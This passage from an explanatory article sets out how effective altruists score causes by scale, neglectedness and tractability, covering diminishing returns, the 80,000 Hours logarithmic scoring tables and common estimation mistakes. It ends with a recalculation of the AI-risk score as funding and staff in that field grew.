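Other values of η arise when funders choose among many opportunities that differ in cost-effectiveness. If cost-effectiveness follows a Pareto distribution, the total money that funders can spend at a cost-effectiveness above *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). If funders take the best opportunities first, then after they have spent *R*, the next one has a cost-effectiveness proportional to *R*^(−1/α). So η is 1/α, and returns are logarithmic only if α is 1.

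Open Philanthropy said in 2021 that it used η = 0.375 for GiveWell's grants, although it has described logarithmic returns as its default for grantmaking. With η = 0.375, the next dollar does only 2.4 times as much good in a field with a tenth of the budget. Assuming logarithmic returns instead would overstate the smaller field's advantage by a factor of about four.

The critique *Against neglectedness* argues that the rate also differs between causes. Building a robust system of global governance takes vastly more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, so the easy tasks in governance should last much longer. A large budget also doesn't prove that the easy tasks have been done. The critic looked at 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list and counted four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which many effective altruists consider the most important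 problem in animal welfare.

The formula can accommodate all this because tractability can differ between causes. The critique applies more strongly to assessors who assume a standard value for tractability and rank causes by budget. It proposes measuring progress at several points in a cause's history and fitting a curve, but acknowledges that this is difficult in practice.

The assumption of logarithmic returns is especially unreliable for very small budgets. When Covid-19 emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have had no appreciable chance of vaccinating billions of people, whereas doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would. One person who assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause could not recommend it to donors because they could find no organisation working on it. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable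 starting point for someone who knows little about a problem, but in both these cases specific knowledge of the problem was a reason to set them aside.

### Best guesses about a threshold

*Against neglectedness* adds that returns need not diminish for causes that do good only once the work is complete, since every hour of the necessary work counts equally. Cotton-Barratt's model also assumes that a cause does no good until the work reaches a threshold, but its returns still diminish because the assessor doesn't know where the threshold is.

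*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* contrasts building a cruise ship with proving Fermat's last theorem. The logarithmic model doesn't suit the ship, whose builders know the cost to within a factor of two or three. It does suit the theorem, because for all Fermat knew, a proof might have needed another six months of effort, and it took more than three centuries.

The post's main warning is against treating a best guess of the difficulty as certain. Suppose the world will spend $10 billion on a problem before some deadline, and the best guess is that a solution takes $12 billion. A group of donors who could add $4 billion might conclude that success depends on them. But if their belief is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $1.2 billion to $120 billion, their money raises the chance of success by ln(14/10)/ln(100), or about 7 percentage points. Treating the best guess as certain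 therefore overstates the value of their contribution about fourteenfold.

In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the error can also go the other way. If the donors had only $1 billion, the best guess would imply that their money was useless, because the total of $11 billion would fall short of the $12 billion needed. On the wider view, their money adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success. He also noted that extra work on such problems more often affects when they are solved than whether they are ever solved. The example depends on having a deadline, and without one the calculation for fusion is a better model.

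### Leverage in place of neglectedness

Some problems have roughly constant returns, such as clearing a heap of rubbish when every tonne costs the same to remove. The usual definitions fit these problems awkwardly, because tractability rises in proportion to the budget even though the job gets no easier.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, proposed a different split for such cases. Let *X* be the percentage of the problem solved and *W* the work done so far, and let *W*₀ be the total work that a full solution requires. Then

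d*X*/d*W* = (100/*W*₀) × [(d*X*/d*W*) / (100/*W*₀)]

The first factor is the average progress per unit of work over the whole problem, which measures how easy the problem is overall. The second, called leverage, is progress at the current margin divided by that average. A leverage of 3 means the next worker achieves three times as much as the average worker will.

If the heap of rubbish costs $10,000 to clear, overall ease is 0.01% per dollar and leverage is 1 throughout. Leverage falls as work proceeds if returns diminish, and rises if they increase. It can also be high in a crowded field if the people there have overlooked the best opportunities. The drawback is that an assessor has to estimate *W*₀, which nobody knows for a problem of unknown difficulty. MacAskill and colleagues still considered Cotton-Barratt's definitions perfectly sensible, and most intuitive when returns are logarithmic.

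### Limits on an approach, and problems that grow on paper

Lizka Vaintrob, who has written a guide to mistakes in these estimates, accepts Kwa's argument but thinks people misapply the hundredfold range. The range describes problems, whereas donors fund approaches, and an approach may be able to solve only a small part of a problem however much money it receives. Alternative proteins, for example, are one approach to the suffering of farmed animals. If they could never remove more than 5% of that suffering, a doubling of resources that achieved a tenth of their potential would solve 0.5% of the problem. An assessor who assumed the usual 10% would overestimate the progress by a factor of twenty. Vaintrob recommends counting only the part of the problem that the approach can reach, and reducing the problem's scale to match.

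She also warns that assessors can raise a problem's rating just by defining it more broadly. Suppose a project will vaccinate 100 people. An assessor redefines the problem to include another 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone, where no one can reach them. Scale rises by a factor of about 1,000. Neglectedness hardly changes, because almost nobody is spending money on the people in the war zone. Tractability ought to fall, but the assessor relies on the hundredfold range and divides it by 100 at most. The product is now at least ten times higher, although the money will still vaccinate the same 100 people.

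Tractability should fall by a factor of 1,000, since the same vaccinations now solve a thousandth of the share they solved before. That cancels the increase in scale and leaves the good per dollar unchanged. Vaintrob thinks the mistake usually happens by accident, when someone compares a narrow problem with a broad one whose boundaries are vague, and she admits she has made it herself. She advises replacing the broad problem with the part of it where the extra money would go.

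## How 80,000 Hours turned the formula into scores

Problems differ so widely in size and funding that the formula is awkward to use directly. For example, 80,000 Hours compares global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, with factory farming, which received under $100 million at the time of the comparison. To avoid multiplying numbers like these, 80,000 Hours converts each of the three factors into a score on a short scale and adds the scores.

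Robert Wiblin wrote the 80,000 Hours article that sets out the scales. In February 2017, 80,000 Hours redefined solvability as the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve. It suggested that a doubling might remove 10–100% of the damage where progress is easy, and only 1% where it is slow. It thought the new definition made the model mathematically clean, but admitted that solvability was still difficult to score.

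### Scores that add

Every two points on a scale stand for a factor of ten, so one point is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Adding the scores does the work of multiplying the factors, because log(*ABC*) = log *A* + log *B* + log *C*. These are the main anchor points:

| Score | Scale: QALYs saved each year if solved | Scale: cut in extinction risk if solved | Neglectedness: yearly spending | Neglectedness: full-time staff | Solvability: share solved by a doubling |
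|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion | 1 million | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.000001% | $10 billion | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 10,000 | 1% |
| 6 | 100,000 | 0.0001% | $100 million | 1,000 | 10% |
| 8 | 1 million | 0.001% | $10 million | 100 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 million | 0.01% | $1 million | 10 | |
| 12 | 100 million | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer | |
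| 14 | 1 billion | 1% | | | |
| 16 | | 10% | | | |

For example, curing cancer scores 12 for scale and identifying every dangerous asteroid scores 4. Smaller differences count as fractions of a step. Cancer causes 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%, so cancer scores about one point higher.

In the comparison above, global health receives at least 3,000 times as much money as factory farming, a gap of about seven points in neglectedness. That is slightly too large for the scale, which stops at $100 billion. Factory farming has become less neglected since then. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts philanthropic funding to end it at about $400 million a year, which would score 4.8, compared with 6 for $100 million.

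Someone choosing a career can add a fourth score, for personal fit. A person with no relevant skills or motivation scores 0, and one who could become a world leader in the field scores 4. 80,000 Hours omits this score from its own assessments of problems because it depends on the reader. The four-point range represents a factor of 100, and the organisation estimates that top performers often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. The bottom of the scale is harder to justify, because 80,000 Hours thinks that someone who finds the work totally demotivating will achieve almost nothing, yet a score of 0 puts that person only a factor of ten below a reasonable fit.

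### Converting a total back into QALYs

Let *s*, *n* and *v* be the scores for scale, neglectedness and solvability. According to the table, solving the problem saves 10^(2 + *s*/2) QALYs a year, a doubling of resources solves a share 10^(*v*/2 − 4) of it, and 10^(6 − *n*/2) people already work on it. Dividing the benefit of a doubling equally among the extra workers gives the QALYs saved each year by one of them:

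10^(2 + *s*/2) × 10^(*v*/2 − 4) / 10^(6 − *n*/2) = 10^((*s* + *n* + *v*)/2 − 8)

Totals of 20, 24 and 28 points therefore mean 100, 10,000 and 1 million QALYs a year per extra worker, which are the figures 80,000 Hours publishes. The column for extinction risk also matches the formula. Its exponent is (*s* + *n* + *v*)/2 − 19, so at a total of 28 points one more worker cuts the risk by 0.001%, as 80,000 Hours states.

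For example, a disease might cause the loss of 10 million QALYs a year and receive $100 million a year in funding, and doubling that funding might solve 10% of the problem. The disease would score 10 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 6 for solvability. The total of 22 corresponds to 1,000 QALYs per worker-year. In the table, one worker is equivalent to $100,000, so this is $100 per QALY, the same as the formula's result for a similar disease. Multiplying by 1.44 to correct for logarithmic returns would add only about 0.3 points to the total.

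Michael Wiebe, who preferred to merge tractability and neglectedness into one term, doubted whether adding scores made sense. He pointed out that a problem scoring 0 for scale, 0 for solvability and 12 for neglectedness totals 12, while a problem scoring 4, 4 and 2 totals 10. A trivial and hopeless problem seems to rank higher just because nobody works on it.

But a score of 0 stands for a small number, not for zero. Solving the first problem would save 100 QALYs a year, and one person works on it. A second person would solve 0.01% of it and save 0.01 QALY a year, or about four days of healthy life. Solving the other problem would save 10,000 QALYs a year, but 100,000 people already work on it. Doubling their number would save 100 QALYs a year, or 0.001 QALY (about nine hours of healthy life) per extra worker. An extra worker does very little good on either problem, but ten times as much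 on the first.

Wiebe suspected that the disagreement came from the definitions, and it does, because he measured tractability per dollar rather than per doubling. On his measure, the first problem is more tractable, since an extra worker solves 0.01% of it but only 0.00001% of the second.

Zero has no logarithm, so an impossible project, such as building a perpetual motion machine, can't be scored for solvability. Very high neglectedness scores are rare in practice. 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million is spent on any problem unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise. This assumption would limit Wiebe's first problem to 10 points for neglectedness, and the two problems would tie.

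### Choices that move a score

The tables leave room for judgement, and 80,000 Hours misapplies one in its own example. When a problem receives both money and labour, 80,000 Hours uses whichever column gives the lower score, because most of the resources will be there. Its example is a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff, which it scores 4. But the table gives 2 for $10 billion and 6 for 1,000 staff, so the score should be 2. A score of 4 would be right for $1 billion. This is probably a slip, but it makes the problem look ten times more neglected than it is.

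The scale table contains much larger judgements, because each row treats different kinds of benefit as equally good. In the row for 14 points, these are worth the same:

- saving 1 billion QALYs a year
- cutting the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point
- raising world output by $100 trillion a year
- raising the incomes of the poorest 2 billion people by $3 trillion

One QALY is therefore worth $100,000 of world output or $3,000 of income for the poorest, so a dollar that goes to the poorest counts about 33 times as much as a dollar of general growth. 80,000 Hours added the yardstick for poor people's incomes in its 2017 revision, when it also lowered the value it gave to growth in rich countries. Some people would lower that value further, because they think growth speeds up climate change or the invention of dangerous technologies.

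The exchange rate for extinction risk depends heavily on how much future people count. If 8 billion people have an average of 40 years left to live, cutting the risk by 1 percentage point saves them 3.2 billion years of life in total. The table equates that cut with 1 billion healthy years every year, so most of its value must come from later generations. 80,000 Hours gives those generations great weight, but it calls the trade-offs between columns extremely uncertain. A reader who thinks extinction risk is worth a hundredth as much as the table implies would subtract four points from every problem scored in that column.

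Neglectedness depends on whose effort the assessor counts. Ageing contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health, but only a few institutes try to prevent its underlying causes. Most progress probably comes from biomedical researchers working on something else, whose work 80,000 Hours calls indirect effort. 80,000 Hours used to include indirect effort in neglectedness but found it impractical to measure, so since 2017 it has counted only resources intended for the problem. It now accounts for indirect effort by lowering the solvability score.

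Suppose scientists spend $10 million a year directly on ageing, other biomedical research contributes as much as another $990 million would, and doubling all of this would solve 10% of the problem. If an assessor counts all of this research, neglectedness scores 4 and solvability 6. If the assessor counts only the direct spending, neglectedness scores 8, but solvability scores 2, because doubling the direct spending adds just 1% to the total and solves about 0.1% of the problem. The two scores add up to 10 either way. An assessor who counts only direct spending but leaves solvability at 6 will get 14 and overestimate the good done per dollar a hundredfold.

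Lizka Vaintrob describes the closely related mistake of judging scale by a broad version of a problem and neglectedness by a narrow one. Her example is "improving institutional decision-making", a cause that some effective altruists work on. An assessor might rate its scale by imagining that all the world's key institutions became saner, then rate its neglectedness by counting only the people who use that label. Suppose 100 people use it, while 100,000 others, such as auditors and civil service reformers, also make institutions work better. The narrow count gives a neglectedness score of 8 and the full count gives 2, so the mismatch exaggerates the case for the cause a thousandfold.

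Her remedy is again to limit the problem to what the counted work could achieve. She also warns about comparing problems by samples of spending, such as one year's budget in one country. Such a sample covers different shares of the two problems' totals if Americans care unusually strongly about one of them, or if volunteers do much of the work on it.

Even with consistent boundaries, broad and narrow problems may not be comparable. 80,000 Hours points out that malaria will score better than global health because it is an especially promising part of it. Both scores can be correct, but someone who compares malaria with the whole of education will learn little about which field has the better opportunities.

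### How large a gap has to be

Staff at 80,000 Hours were reasonably confident that one problem was better to work on than another if its total score was at least four points higher. They treated a gap of three points or fewer as more of a close call. This rule is cautious, since three points is a factor of 32.

The caution is reasonable, because comparing two problems involves six uncertain scores. If each score has a typical error of one point and the errors are independent, the typical error in the gap is √6, or about 2.4 points. A gap of three points is then only slightly larger than its likely error. Errors in the exchange rates between QALYs and extinction risk add to this, and they don't average out, because they shift every problem in a column together.

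Some totals differed by eight points, which would make one problem 10,000 times better to work on than another. 80,000 Hours did not believe the real differences were so large. A very high score may result from an unnoticed mistake, and work on a problem that seems unimportant may prove useful in unforeseen ways. 80,000 Hours also advised against relying on the conversion from totals to QALYs, which it considered extremely approximate, and acknowledged that its yardsticks did not fully reflect its latest thinking. It preferred to use the scores for relative comparisons and to weigh them alongside other evidence.

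### AI risk as a worked case

Risks from AI have been at the top of the organisation's list since 2016, according to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). The main concern at first was that people would build machines more capable than themselves and fail to control them. In a 2017 profile of the problem, Wiblin gave these scores:

- **Scale, 15 out of 16:** the chance of a serious catastrophe within 100 years was between 1% and 10%.
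- **Neglectedness, 8 out of 12:** the field received about $10 million a year.
- **Solvability, 4 out of 8:** doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1% of its size.

The scale score is 15, midway between the anchors of 14 for a 1% risk and 16 for a 10% risk, and corresponds to a risk of about 3.2%. The total is 27 points, which means one more worker would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 300,000.

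Around that time, AI risk had the highest total of the ten problems on the list, and health in poor countries had the lowest. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* puts the difference at more than a thousandfold, or over six points. That is well above the four-point threshold, but a reader who values reducing extinction risk at a hundredth of the table's rate would subtract four points from the difference.

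80,000 Hours no longer publishes such scores. Its later profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, describes scale and neglectedness in words and estimates, and the organisation now presents its list as a ranking without numbers. Arden Koehler, its website director, explained why in a reply to the EA Forum post *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. She wrote that the calculations behind the scores had not really been driving the organisation's views, and that the results gave a misleading sense of precision. Staff and outside advisers now give their own rankings in surveys, and Koehler decided how to combine them, starting from the previous list. She added that the three factors still substantially drive the organisation's views.

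Without the numbers, readers can no longer see how the factors produce the ranking. One reader complained in *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k* that the verbal ratings were too similar to explain the ranking. AI risk was rated "somewhat neglected" and "moderately tractable", and nuclear security, ranked just below it, was rated "somewhat-to-moderately tractable". The old scores may have been too precise, but a reader who disagreed with one could change it and recalculate the total.

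The total for AI risk needs recalculating because the field has grown. Wiblin put spending at $3 million in 2015 and $9 million in 2017, and the later profile gave about $50 million for 2020. For 2024, Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists $110–130 million from philanthropists, which excludes what AI companies spend on safety.

| Year | Spending on reducing AI risk | Neglectedness score |
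|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3 million | 9.0 |
| 2017 | $9 million | 8.1 |
| 2020 | $50 million | 6.6 |
| 2024 | about $120 million | 5.8 |

Staff numbers give almost the same result. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worked on the problem in 2017, which gives a neglectedness score of 8. Longterm Wiki counts 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, which gives 5.9. The field has grown roughly tenfold, and each tenfold increase lowers the score by two points. If scale and solvability have not changed, the total falls from 27 to about 25, and one more worker now reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 3 million.

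A broader definition of the field would lower the score further. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, meaning efforts to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and to keep those systems in check. It also says that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing the risks from AI as a whole, and a field of 10,000 would score 4. The larger figure covers other dangers, such as small groups using AI to seize power, so an assessor who uses it should count those dangers when scoring scale too.

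The score for scale may also have risen. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at around 10%, though with great uncertainty. That would raise the score from 15 to 16, recovering one of the two points lost as the workforce grew. For the total to return to 27, doubling today's workforce of about 1,000 would have to remove about 3% of the risk, three times the share that Wiblin expected from doubling a workforce of 100.
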